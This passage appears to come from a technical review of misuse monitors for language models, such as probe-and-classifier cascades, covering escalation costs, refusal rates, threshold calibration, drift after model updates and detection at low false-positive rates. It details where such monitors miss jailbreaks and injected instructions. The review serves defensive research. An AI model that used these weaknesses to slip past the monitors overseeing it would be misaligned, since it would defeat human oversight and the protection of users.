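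If hardening doubled the escalation rate, the text cascade would use only 23% more compute, because most of its compute goes to screening everything. The production system would use nearly twice as much as before, because almost all of its compute goes to second checks, but it would still need only about a quarter of the text cascade's compute. Anthropic puts the production system's overhead at roughly 1% when applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic, so a doubling would bring it to about 2%.

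#### Refusals

Anthropic presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from 0.38%, the figure in the original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper (Sharma et al., 2025). In the new comparison, Anthropic's own implementation of the previous generation refused 0.073%, and the drop from that baseline is about 32%.

Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Moving from the text cascade to the production system raised the refusal rate from 0.036% to 0.050%, or by about 1,400 refusals a day on the hypothetical service. But the production system is much cheaper to run and may also be more robust. Part of the increase could reflect different traffic, since the text cascade guarded Claude Opus 4. The measurement periods may also differ. According to an appendix, the refusal rates come from the first week after deployment, but the 0.05% also describes the month-long shadow run.

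The exchange classifier and the text cascade both guarded Opus 4, and comparing them hints that the cascade's two stages make correlated errors. Cunningham and colleagues set the exchange classifier and the cascade's second stage each to flag 0.1% of WildChat on its own. If the two stages made independent errors, a first stage that escalated only 10% of traffic should have cut refusals about tenfold. Refusals hardly changed, from 0.038% with the exchange classifier to 0.036% with the cascade. The first stage apparently escalated nearly everything that the second would have refused. The evidence is indirect, because the two systems used different versions of Claude Haiku and some refusals were correct, but it suggests that this cascade saved money and did little to prevent false alarms.

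#### Vulnerabilities

The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, where the previous generation's rate would have produced about 3.7 and the text cascade's rate about 1.7. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, a range that includes all four rates in the table. Even this interval assumes that queries are independent, but testers' repeated attempts at one idea are not.

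Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions and restructured the rewards before testing the last two systems. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks (methods that work across many questions) for the text cascade, and its count of five apparently excludes these. The results are good evidence that the production system is hard to break and takes little compute to run, but much weaker evidence that it is harder to break than the text cascade.

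### Why a probe's mistake can count twice

In the simplest cascade, the probe's score has no further effect once an item reaches the second stage. Anthropic's production system keeps it, with slightly more than half the weight:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe gives a harmless chemistry question a logit of 4 and the system refuses anything with a final logit above 0. (Anthropic's real threshold is not public.) This mistaken score triggers the escalation and also adds 2.2 to the final logit. The classifier then has to give the question a logit below about −4.9 to clear it, whereas any logit below 0 would be enough if the classifier decided alone.

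Escalation also selects for such mistakes. A benign item reaches the second stage only if its probe score was unusually high, so the probe errors that enter the average mostly raise it. The final score is therefore correlated with the first-stage score even if the probe and the classifier make independent errors.

The weighting can also prevent false alarms. If an item barely qualifies for escalation, with a probe logit of −1, and the classifier wrongly gives it a logit of 1, the final logit is −0.1 and the system lets it through. Averaging caught more attacks in the experiment on combined scores described earlier, so Anthropic had a good reason to keep the probe's score. But Cunningham and colleagues did not publish a comparison of the two decision rules on benign traffic, which would matter most for scientists, whose questions the probe flagged more often.

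Retraining the probe on attacks is therefore riskier in this system than the cost example suggests. If retraining raises the probe's scores on some benign text, more of that text reaches the second stage, where the higher scores also raise the final logit.

### Deferring only the uncertain middle

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade for Gemini that gives no second look to the highest probe scores. It uses two thresholds:

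- below the lower one, the system lets the prompt through;
- between the two, a language model decides;
- above the upper one, the system flags the prompt immediately.

The final FPR is then a sum:

final FPR = share of benign items above the upper threshold + share in the middle × chance that the language model flags them

A better language model can reduce only the second term. If 0.1% of benign traffic scores above the upper threshold, the final FPR can't fall below 0.1%.

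The design makes sense because the language model makes mistakes too, and they are not the same as the probe's. Kramár and colleagues report these error rates for their selected probe and for Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier:

| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | 11.48% | 19.67% |
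| Attacks using known evasion methods missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Disguised attacks missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Flash raised fewer false alarms than the probe on ordinary prompts and missed far fewer disguised attacks, but it flagged about twice as many short hard negatives. Sending every suspicious prompt to Flash would let through some attacks that the probe had caught with high confidence.

The method for choosing the thresholds starts with the language model classifying every prompt. It then saves calls to the model by automatically clearing the lowest-scoring prompts or flagging the highest-scoring ones. Each change adds error, or removes it if the probe was right where the language model was wrong. The two choices don't affect each other, so the method can keep taking whichever adds less error per call saved. The error weights described earlier penalise false alarms on ordinary prompts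 most heavily, so automatic flagging is attractive only where almost no ordinary prompts score that high.

The best cascade with Flash deferred about 8% of cases and had a lower weighted error than either component alone. Deferring more cases raised the error. A cheaper setting, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, also had a lower error than Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. Their test data also contain a large share of attacks, so the deferral rate on live traffic could be quite different.

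Hardening a cascade by reducing its lower threshold sends more prompts to the language model, which mainly adds computation. Reducing the upper threshold creates final false alarms. Retraining can also create them if it pushes benign prompts from the middle range past the upper threshold.

McKenzie and colleagues built an earlier cascade that also deferred uncertain cases. It sent the conversations in a batch with probe scores closest to the median to a language model, then averaged the two scores. For the same compute, this worked better than either detector alone. They argued that a cascade could tolerate a first-stage FPR of 20–40%, where their probes caught many more cases than at 1%.

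Looking for uncertain cases near the median makes sense only when about half the items are positive, as in their tests. In misuse monitoring, the median conversation is ordinary and attacks should rank near the top, so escalating the middle 5% would use the whole budget on harmless conversations.

### Guaranteeing an escalation budget

Choosing a fixed share of each batch also makes the system wait for the batch and always use its full budget, even on checks that don't help. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed share with a threshold applied to each item as it arrives.

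They also change what the threshold applies to. A second probe on the same activations estimates how much the second stage would improve the verdict:

delegation value = probability the second stage gives the correct label − probability the first probe gives it

A negative delegation value means that the second check would make things worse. In one test case, the first probe correctly scored a harmless report on a wrist scan as low-stakes. A rule that escalates uncertain cases sent the report to the second stage, which rated it as almost certainly high-stakes. The delegation value was −0.95, and the second probe correctly predicted that the check would make things worse.

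Pona and colleagues set the threshold by testing candidates in order from strict to lenient. For each one, they count the escalations in a calibration set and test whether the true escalation rate could exceed the budget. They stop at the first candidate that fails, then choose the best performer among those that passed. The true escalation rate at the chosen threshold is within the budget with at least 90% probability.

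For this certainty, a threshold must escalate a smaller share of the calibration items than the budget allows. With a 5% budget and 1,000 calibration items, it can escalate at most 40, or 4%. With 10,000 items, the limit is about 4.7%.

The guarantee held in tests. Over 500 random splits with a budget of 30%, the escalation rate exceeded the budget in 3.0% to 8.6% of trials, depending on the version of the method and the second stage. With a strong second stage and a budget of 35%, the AUROC was 4.0 points higher than with median-based selection. With a weak second stage, the method escalated only about 35% of items even when the budget was 80%.

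These results don't show that the method would work for misuse monitoring at a low FPR. Pona and colleagues used test sets in which half the items were positive, tried no budget below 5%, and measured AUROC and accuracy instead of TPR at a low FPR. The guarantee limits the number of second checks, not wrong refusals, and it assumes that future traffic resembles the calibration set. Both probes also use the same activations, so an attack that misleads one may well mislead the other.

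When retraining raises benign scores, the recalibrated threshold rises too, and the second stage never checks attacks that score below it. As with a fixed false-positive budget, the retraining then leads to missed attacks rather than more second-stage checks.

### Which stage costs more

The cost formula also gives the break-even rule mentioned earlier. The second stage costs more in total than the first when

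second-stage cost / first-stage cost > 1 / escalation rate

Kisielewicz and colleagues put the break-even price of a second check at about $0.0005, assuming a 5% escalation rate and a hosted classifier that costs about $26 per million web requests.

A probe needs so little compute that the second stage almost always accounts for most of the compute in a cascade. In the corrected Gemma example, a small text classifier needs about 12,000 times as many operations per token as the probe, so the two stages would use the same amount of compute at an escalation rate of 0.008%. At 5.5%, the second stage uses about 660 times as much as the first. A developer who wants to reduce the total should therefore reduce escalations or find a second stage that needs less compute, and can ignore the probe's share.

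The rule doesn't determine whether the second checks are worth paying for. An escalation rate of 5.5% adds little to Anthropic's computing bill but would be impossible if people did the checks. At the three minutes per check assumed earlier, the hypothetical service would need about 3,400 reviewers.

A second stage with limited capacity can also fill up with false alarms. Kisielewicz and colleagues consider one that can examine ten web requests a second, behind a first stage that escalates 5% of benign traffic. It would reach capacity at about 200 ordinary requests a second. If the benign requests resembled attacks, it would reach capacity at 99 a second with one hosted classifier as the first stage, and at 30 with a simple trained one.

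## Whether a threshold keeps its false-positive rate on real traffic

The earlier calculations of refusals and second checks assume that a monitor set to flag 1% of benign traffic does flag 1%. In tests, the actual rate is often several times the intended one. Operators set the threshold on one collection of benign text and apply it to another, and they sometimes also replace the language model that the probe reads.

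### Setting the threshold

The operator scores a calibration set, which should contain only benign examples that the developers did not use to train the probe. The operator then sets the threshold so that the budgeted share of these examples scores above it, and applies the same threshold to live traffic.

A threshold's false-positive rate does not depend on harmful examples. In *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, Berlin (2026) counts this as an advantage because benign traffic is plentiful and fairly stable, while attacks change quickly and are hard to collect.

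The method's weakness is that the threshold depends on only a few scores. With 200 examples, a 1% threshold depends on the top two, and another 200 from the same source would have a different top two. If the operator sets the threshold at the second-highest score, the realised FPR will average about 1%, but in any one case it could easily be as low as 0.1% or as high as 2.8%. Even a threshold at the highest of the 200 scores has a 13% chance of an FPR above 1%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 299 examples.

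### How many benign examples a low rate needs

Measuring a low FPR is as difficult as setting one. Five alarms in 500 benign prompts is a rate of 1%, but true rates from roughly 0.3% to 2.3% are compatible with that result. The usual approximation for the 95% interval around a measured rate *p* is

*p* ± 2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of benign examples. Berlin turns this into a planning rule. To know a small rate to within a fraction *r* of its value, an operator needs about

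*n* ≈ 4 / (*r*² × *p*)

examples. The rule gives these sample sizes:

| FPR | Within 50% of its value | Within 25% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.05% | 32,000 | 128,000 | 800,000 |

Showing only that the rate is below some limit takes fewer examples. About 6,000 benign items without a single alarm are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the FPR is below 0.05%, because a monitor at exactly 0.05% would raise no alarms on that many items only 5% of the time. With one alarm, the number needed rises to about 9,500. The test is hard to pass even for a monitor that meets the limit. A monitor with a true FPR of 0.04% would raise about 2.4 alarms in 6,000 items on average, and its FPR would have to be about 0.012% for it to have an even chance of raising none.

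Calibration works very well with enough data from the right source. Berlin calibrated a fraud detector on 59,706 legitimate card payments and tested it on 139,315 others from the same dataset. The threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate flagged 0.1005% of the test payments, and the threshold for 0.01% flagged 13 of them, or 0.0093% (95% interval 0.005% to 0.016%). The test payments were a random sample of the same data, but live traffic is never sampled that way.

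### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested thresholds on prompts from a different source than the calibration set. They set the thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to real user prompts from WildChat and ToxicChat. They tested their four detectors based on internal signals, and a fifth that looks for unusual wording in the text, on each of four language models.

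On ToxicChat, the actual false-positive rate of MTK, the detector that compares prompts with a reference bank, ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% depending on the language model. The linear probe's rate ranged from 12.4% to 19.8%. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the budget, one of them only barely, at 5.2%.

A calibration set of 200 prompts is small, so some of the excess could have been chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone would push the measured rate above about 9% only one time in twenty, and most combinations were above that even after correcting for the number of comparisons. They also calibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly set. These thresholds produced fewer false alarms than the Dolly threshold, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of an attack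 hardly changed the results, so hidden attacks among the real prompts were not the explanation either.

Part of the cause is the data used to build the detectors. The benign data for MTK and the linear probe included 300 other Dolly prompts, so both had learned to give Dolly-like text low scores. A threshold set on more Dolly text was then too low for other text. This can't be the only cause, because the text-based detector used no such data and still flagged 12.2% to 17.4% of ToxicChat.

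Setting the threshold on ToxicChat itself brought the rate back to about 5%, at a considerable cost in detection. These are the results for the linear probe, averaged over the twelve attack families:

| Language model | ToxicChat flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
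| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

A developer who calibrated the Llama-2 probe on Dolly could have reported that it catches 95% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. On real prompts, the probe reached that detection rate only by flagging about a fifth of them. At a 5% false-positive rate on real prompts, its detection rate was 25 percentage points lower, and at 1% it fell further.

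### Why the source of a prompt affects its score

A probe can learn a text's source as well as the request it contains. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 public datasets of attacks and benign prompts. Eleven contained only attacks or only benign prompts, so for those, any sign of the source also revealed the label. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the activations in 89% of cases, and in 96.6% when the activations were converted into more interpretable features.

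When Fomin held out one dataset at a time from training and tested the probe on it, AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower than when the test data came from the same sources as the training data. The study measured how well probes rank prompts, not how well thresholds transfer. Still, if a probe's scores depend on a source's style, benign text from a new source will probably score in a different range, and a frozen threshold can't adjust for the shift.

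### A limit of 0.1% that became 6%

A much larger calibration set does not solve the problem if live traffic looks different. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) describe a detector that stores the activations of known harmful and benign inputs. It finds the stored examples nearest to each new input at several layers and scores the input by the share of them that are harmful. They tuned the detector on more than 15,000 benign examples of text and images, choosing thresholds that missed as few attacks as possible while flagging no more than 0.1% of the benign examples.

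They then tested it on about 1,000 benign inputs, partly from other sources:

| Language model | Input | Threshold (0 to 1) | Realised FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | Images | 0.06 | 11% |
| Gemma-3 | Text | 0.61 | 6% |
| Phi-3.5 | Text | 0.65 | 0.5% |
| SmolVLM2 | Text | 0.85 | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3 | Images | 0.95 | none observed |
| SmolVLM2 | Images | 0.96 | none observed |

The worst false-positive rate on text was sixty times the 0.1% limit. Most of Gemma-3's false alarms came from two sources, one of which was the Dolly collection. In the previous experiment, Dolly text made thresholds too low because it scored lower than real prompts, but here it scored high enough to trigger alarms. How difficult a text is evidently depends on the detector. Azov and colleagues state that the limit was only a rule for choosing settings and does not guarantee the rate in use.

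The search for settings may have added to the false positives. For each language model, Azov and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and neighbour counts and kept the one that missed the fewest attacks within the false-positive limit. Such a search tends to favour combinations that happen to suit the benign examples used in it. For images on Phi-3.5, a simpler version that used a common configuration and tuned only the threshold raised no false positives and had a slightly better overall score.

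### Traffic that changes from week to week

Even a calibration set drawn from an operator's own traffic becomes outdated. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) covers a different kind of monitor, which looks for customers who use many accounts to copy a model from its answers. Thresholds set on early weeks of traffic to trigger an alarm in 1% of harmless weeks triggered one in 12% of later harmless weeks. Later weeks contained more extreme individual users than any week in the calibration data, and the traffic as a whole had drifted.

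Shuffling past accounts to create artificial weeks did not help, because it destroyed the clusters and trends found in real traffic. Using complete past weeks worked better, but only one of the tests compared kept its false-alarm rate within 1%. The others raised false alarms in 2.9% to 14.2% of weeks. These figures do not apply to activation monitors, which score single exchanges. However, the sample-size formulas above also treat benign items as independent, and a user who sends a hundred similar chemistry questions adds much less information than a hundred different users.

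A threshold can fail in this way even when the detector is as good as before. *SpecGuard* (2026) presents a detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. The detector relies on how often one model accepts the next words that another proposes. On harmless inputs, the average acceptance rate ranged from 0.68 for news summaries to 0.83 for mathematics problems. Acceptance rates on triggered inputs were far lower than both, so the detector could still separate triggered from harmless inputs on every kind of task, but a threshold tuned to one task would give a different FPR on another. *SpecGuard* recommends keeping the detector and resetting the threshold on representative traffic.

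### When the developer updates the language model

A probe scores the activations of one particular model. In a new version of that model, the same prompt produces different activations and therefore a different score. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how this affects false alarms. They trained linear probes on open models with up to 9 billion parameters, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then ran the unchanged probe and threshold on an updated version of the model. They averaged the results over 1,000 random splits of the prompts into calibration and test sets.

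Their 18 cases cover 16 public updates. Nine cases started from a base model, one not yet trained to follow instructions, and the update was usually its chat version. The FPR at least doubled in eight of these. The other nine were mostly updates from one chat model to another, or later stages of training. The FPR at least doubled in two of those and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also differed in how the model received its prompts, so the type of update may not fully explain the contrast.

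These are some of the results, with the change in FPR averaged over the splits:

| Update | FPR multiplied by | Attacks caught before | Attacks caught after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B chat to Llama-3.1-8B chat | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
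| Qwen2-7B chat to Qwen2.5-7B chat | 1.03 | 74.3% | 69.7% | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the worst case, the average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. An operator who looked only at the attacks caught would have thought the monitor had improved. In the last row, the monitor missed most attacks but raised hardly any false alarms. AUROC barely changed in either case. It measures how harmful scores compare with benign ones, so raising both by the same amount doesn't change it.

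Most of the change in FPR came from a shift in the average benign score and a change in the spread of benign scores. Together, these accounted for the new FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of the 63 cases for which Shire and Kim had registered a prediction. The shift alone did so in 73%. In the earlier retraining example, a shift of half a standard deviation raised the FPR from 1% to 3.4%. If the spread had also grown by a fifth, the FPR would have reached 6.4%.

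### Which repairs worked

Shire and Kim also compared ways of fixing the problem without new labels. The results below are for the first group of nine cases, where 1.0 means that the FPR was back at its 1% target:

| Repair | FPR relative to target |
|---|---|
| New threshold from stored benign prompts | 0.98–1.02 |
| New threshold from fresh benign prompts | 0.96–1.02 |
| Threshold at its old rank in live traffic | 0.98–1.09 |
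| The same, if harmful traffic rises from 1% to 5% | 0.12–0.31 |
| Activations rescaled using live traffic | 4.7–24.4 |

The best and simplest repair is for the operator to keep the benign prompts used for calibration, score them with the updated model and pick a new threshold. This needs no retraining, but it only restores the FPR. For Mistral's chat version, detection was 35.1% after the repair, compared with 39.6% before the update.

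Setting the threshold from live traffic instead of known benign prompts is risky. If attacks become more common, they make up more of the highest scores and raise the threshold when the operator most needs to catch them. Rescaling failed because the average activation in live traffic differs from the average in the probe's training data. The training data was half harmful, so its average lay between the two classes. Live traffic is nearly all benign, so treating its average as the midpoint shifts ordinary prompts towards the harmful side.

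A more complex repair mapped the new model's activations back into the old model's activation space. One version left the FPR off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case tested, and another did so in about half the cases.

The stored prompts must be benign. When high-scoring harmful prompts made up 1% of the set, they used up the 1% false-positive budget, and the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of attacks. The set must also be large enough for the budget. Shire and Kim used 1,000 prompts, which is reasonable for a 1% rate. At 0.05%, a set that size would produce an average of 0.5 false alarms, so an operator with that budget needs tens of thousands of prompts.

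### Numerical noise

Scores change slightly even when nobody updates anything, because rounding depends on details such as the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes at once. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, varied the batch size and numerical precision on three open models and compared the same probe's verdicts on the same prompts. Only 0.076% of the verdicts changed.

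The 0.076% is larger than a budget of 0.05%, but the budget limits false positives, while the 0.076% counts changes in both directions, which were about equally common. Changes also affect only items that score very close to the threshold, and at a strict threshold few benign items do. Suppose benign scores are normally distributed and rounding moves each one by about a hundredth of a standard deviation. At a threshold with a 0.05% FPR, two runs over 10 million benign exchanges would disagree on about 200 of them, so some false alarms would fall on different users, but the total would stay at about 5,000.

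Khatri's data can't confirm this directly because the tasks were judging film reviews and recognising spam, with about 1,000 test examples each. Khatri expects safety probes at low false-positive rates to be more sensitive.

Noise matters more when the probe reads the model's reply. A tiny difference can change one generated word, and everything after it may differ. By the 20th token, 2.8% of verdicts had changed. The rate was 0.15% where the generated text had matched at every point checked, and 12.9% where it had not. An operator who investigates a false alarm should score the saved reply, because a newly generated one may not trigger the alarm again.

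### Why hardening can make drift more expensive

Rounding moves scores in both directions, whereas new users or a new model can move nearly all benign scores the same way. For a small shift of that kind, the number of extra false alarms is roughly

benign traffic × density of benign scores at the threshold × size of the shift

The density is highest near the typical benign score and falls off towards the extremes. An operator who hardens a monitor by lowering its threshold moves it to where benign scores are denser, so the same shift carries more of them across. The table uses the four thresholds from the earlier example of disguised attacks, with 10 million benign exchanges a day, and raises every benign score by a tenth of a standard deviation:

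| Threshold | FPR before | FPR after | Extra false alarms a day | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.29 | 0.05% | 0.07% | 2,100 | 42% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 1.3% | 30,000 | 30% |
| 1.50 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 140,000 | 21% |
| 0.66 | 25% | 29% | 330,000 | 13% |

At the lowest threshold, the shift causes about 160 times as many extra false alarms as at the highest. The relative increase is larger at higher thresholds, so strict thresholds are more likely to end up with a false-positive rate (FPR) that is a multiple of their budget. Shire and Kim's results fit this, since the FPR at least doubled in ten cases with a 1% target but in only five with a 5% target. For users, the number of false alarms matters more than the relative increase.

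SALLIE's results also fit the pattern. Across all six combinations of model and input, the lower the threshold, the higher the realised FPR. On Phi-3.5, SALLIE flagged an image if as few as about 6% of its nearest neighbours were harmful. Hardly any benign images in the tuning data met that threshold, but 11% of those in the test data did. Six combinations with different settings are weak evidence, and Azov and colleagues did not test the effect of the threshold separately.

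The other forms of hardening add work without adding density. Each round of retraining on attacks requires a new threshold. Berlin recommends recalibrating at every release and converting raw scores to a fixed scale on which, for example, 0.5 always corresponds to an FPR of 0.1%. Systems that use the score can then keep their settings.

An ensemble has more thresholds that can drift than a single detector does. In the earlier example, five independent detectors are each limited to an FPR of 0.2%. Calibrating each one to the same relative precision as a 1% threshold takes five times as many benign examples. If an update then raises one detector's FPR to 3% and the other four stay at 0.2%, the FPR of the whole system rises to about 3.8%.

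Developers can also harden the language model itself, which may raise the monitor's FPR more than other training does. Shire and Kim briefly fine-tuned copies of the base version of Mistral-7B on different datasets and left the probes unchanged. After training on general instructions, the FPR was at most 1.6 times its target on any layer tested. After equally brief training on safety data, it reached 21 times the target on the worst layer. They suspect that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful, but they did not demonstrate this. Each result comes from a single training run.

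## How robustness claims change at a fixed low false-positive rate

Researchers often support robustness claims with AUROC, or with the detection rate at a threshold that flags more benign traffic than an operator could accept. At a false-positive rate of 1% or less, the same monitor often catches far fewer attacks. The stricter test can also favour a probe, because a large advantage at a 1% false-positive rate may barely raise its AUROC.

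### From AUROC to detection at one threshold

If benign and harmful scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the AUROC determines the whole ROC curve. Let *d* be the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations. The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one then has mean *d* and standard deviation √2, so

AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The threshold for a given FPR is −Φ⁻¹(FPR), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The TPR is the share of harmful scores above that threshold:

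TPR = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) + Φ⁻¹(FPR))

For an AUROC of 0.95, *d* is 2.33. The threshold for a 1% FPR is also 2.33, exactly in the middle of the harmful scores, so the monitor catches half of them. The formula gives these detection rates:

| AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | At 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% | 50% |
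| 0.999 | 99.7% | 98% | 90% | 86% |

Real monitors can catch less than normal distributions predict. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied language models that review an AI agent's actions and found that logistic distributions describe their scores well at low FPRs. A logistic distribution produces extreme values more often than a normal one. If the benign and harmful scores have the same spread, the odds of flagging a harmful item are a fixed multiple of the odds of flagging a benign one. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a multiple of about 66, which gives a TPR of 78% at a 5% FPR, 40% at 1% and 6% at 0.1%. With the same AUROC, normal distributions give a similar TPR at a 5% FPR but one more than three times as high at 0.1%.

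The TPR at a fixed FPR also depends on how widely the attack scores spread. If both benign and attack scores are normal, but the attack scores have half the standard deviation, an AUROC of 0.95 gives a TPR of 65% at a 5% FPR, 16% at 1% and 0.6% at 0.1%. The TPR falls this sharply because few attack scores are far enough above their mean to reach the higher thresholds.

*PSA*, a forum post for alignment researchers, recommends reporting the TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plotting the ROC curve on log-log axes. Small test sets are one obstacle to doing this. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy et al., 2026) tested probes that detect faulty tool calls and gave AUROC as its main result, with the FPR at a 90% TPR in an appendix. It used about 225 test calls for each language model, most of them correct, so a threshold for a 1% FPR would have depended on about two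 calls.

### Detectors that rank well and catch little

The study by Tehabsim and colleagues shows how far real detectors can fall short. At a false-positive budget of 1%, none of their internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over the twelve families, although the highest average AUROC was 0.962. Those two figures come from different detectors. These are the results for three detectors on Llama-3, with thresholds set on real users' prompts:

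| Detector | Average AUROC | Attacks caught at 5% budget | At 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |

GradSafe compares the weight changes that training on a prompt would cause with those that training on known unsafe prompts would cause. Tehabsim and colleagues adapted it to Llama-3 themselves, so their GradSafe results may not reflect the original version.

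Ranking the detectors by AUROC reverses their order at the 1% false-positive budget. The linear probe ranked first at that budget even though it flagged fewer benign prompts, with a realised FPR of 0.4% compared with 0.6% for the other two. These rates correspond to only two and three false alarms among 500 benign test prompts.

The detector that looks for unusual wording is a more extreme example. On Llama-2, its average AUROC was 0.574, hardly better than guessing, while MTK's was 0.935. But at a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 17.1% of attacks and MTK caught 12.5%. Its average was higher because it detected every attack in the SAA family, but it caught only about a tenth of the rest and was ineffective against most families.

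MTK's results for the same family on Llama-2 show how sharply detection can depend on the threshold. MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA. It caught 11.4% of the attacks at a realised FPR of 5.4%, where the equal-variance formula predicts about 73%, and it caught all of them at an FPR of 7.6%.

Such a jump happens when nearly all the attacks have similar scores. If every SAA prompt had the same score, higher than 94.2% of benign scores, the AUROC would be 0.942. The TPR would be zero until the FPR reached 5.8% and 100% from there on, which is close to what happened with MTK.

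On a service with 10 million benign exchanges a day, raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% would add about 220,000 false alarms a day. In the test, the same increase meant flagging 38 benign prompts instead of 27, so a slightly different calibration set could change whether the monitor catches almost none of this family or all of it.

A monitor can also miss an attack family because it doesn't reliably score those attacks above benign inputs. The linear probe on Llama-3 had an AUROC of only 0.586 for SAA, so lowering its threshold would add false alarms nearly as fast as detections. Developers need better training data or a different design for that probe. For MTK on Llama-2, a small change in the threshold would be enough if the operator could accept an FPR of 7.6%.

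The problem extended beyond SAA. Tehabsim and colleagues looked for families of at least 50 prompts on which a detector had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20% at a 5% false-positive budget. They found at least one such family in 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and language model, and in 9 of the 16 when they excluded SAA.

All of these results are for published attacks that were not adapted to the detector. Attackers who could test prompts against it would probably evade it more often, so even the low detection rates may be overestimates.

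### An agent monitor with a certified threshold

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* sets thresholds more cautiously, accepting one only if the calibration data show with 95% confidence that the FPR is within budget. This check assumes that future benign traffic comes from the same source as the calibration data.

One test used the task of recognising high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues. Before analysing the operating points, the study set a requirement that the monitor catch at least 80% of positive cases at budgets of both 5% and 10%. The results at the 5% budget were:

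| Information used | AUROC | Positive cases caught | Realised FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the input | 0.940 | 37.8% | 0.3% |
| Activations | 0.945 | 50.0% | 1.0% |
| Both | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% |

The combined monitor missed the 80% requirement despite its AUROC of 0.957. It missed it at the 10% budget too, with 74.2%.

The monitor was better than it appears in the comparison with a 5% budget. With only 69 benign calibration scores, the certified threshold had to be the highest of them, and the realised FPR was 0.7%, far below the budget. At that FPR, the equal-variance formula predicts a TPR of about 48% for this AUROC, but the monitor caught 64%. A larger calibration set might have allowed a lower threshold and more detections within the same budget.

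Adding activations to the words-only monitor raised detection by 26.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 15.3 to 42.7. Part of the gain may come from the combined monitor's slightly higher FPR, 0.66% compared with 0.33%. These rates are very uncertain because they correspond to two alarms and one alarm on about 300 benign inputs. Under the normal formula, raising the words-only monitor's FPR to 0.66% would add about 9 points to its TPR, so most of the measured gain would remain.

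At the 10% budget, the gain was 7.6 points, and its interval included zero. In AgentDojo, where the monitor had to predict whether an agent would carry out an injected instruction, adding activations did not improve detection at either budget.

The AgentDojo test also shows that AUROC can measure performance on a different task from the one the alarm policy performs. A probe that averages activations over the request had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual runs of the agent. The alarm policy covered ten runs of each case and counted a false alarm if any safe run scored above the threshold. At the threshold certified for a 5% false-alarm rate across cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed the injection at least once. The study labels its evidence insufficient because it had planned for at least 40 such cases, but catching two more would have raised the probe's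 detection rate to only 5%.

Another benchmark had only 23 independent benign units for calibration. Certifying that even the strictest threshold keeps the FPR within 5% takes 59, so the study set no threshold there. An infinitely high threshold would have given an FPR of zero, but only because the monitor could never raise an alarm.

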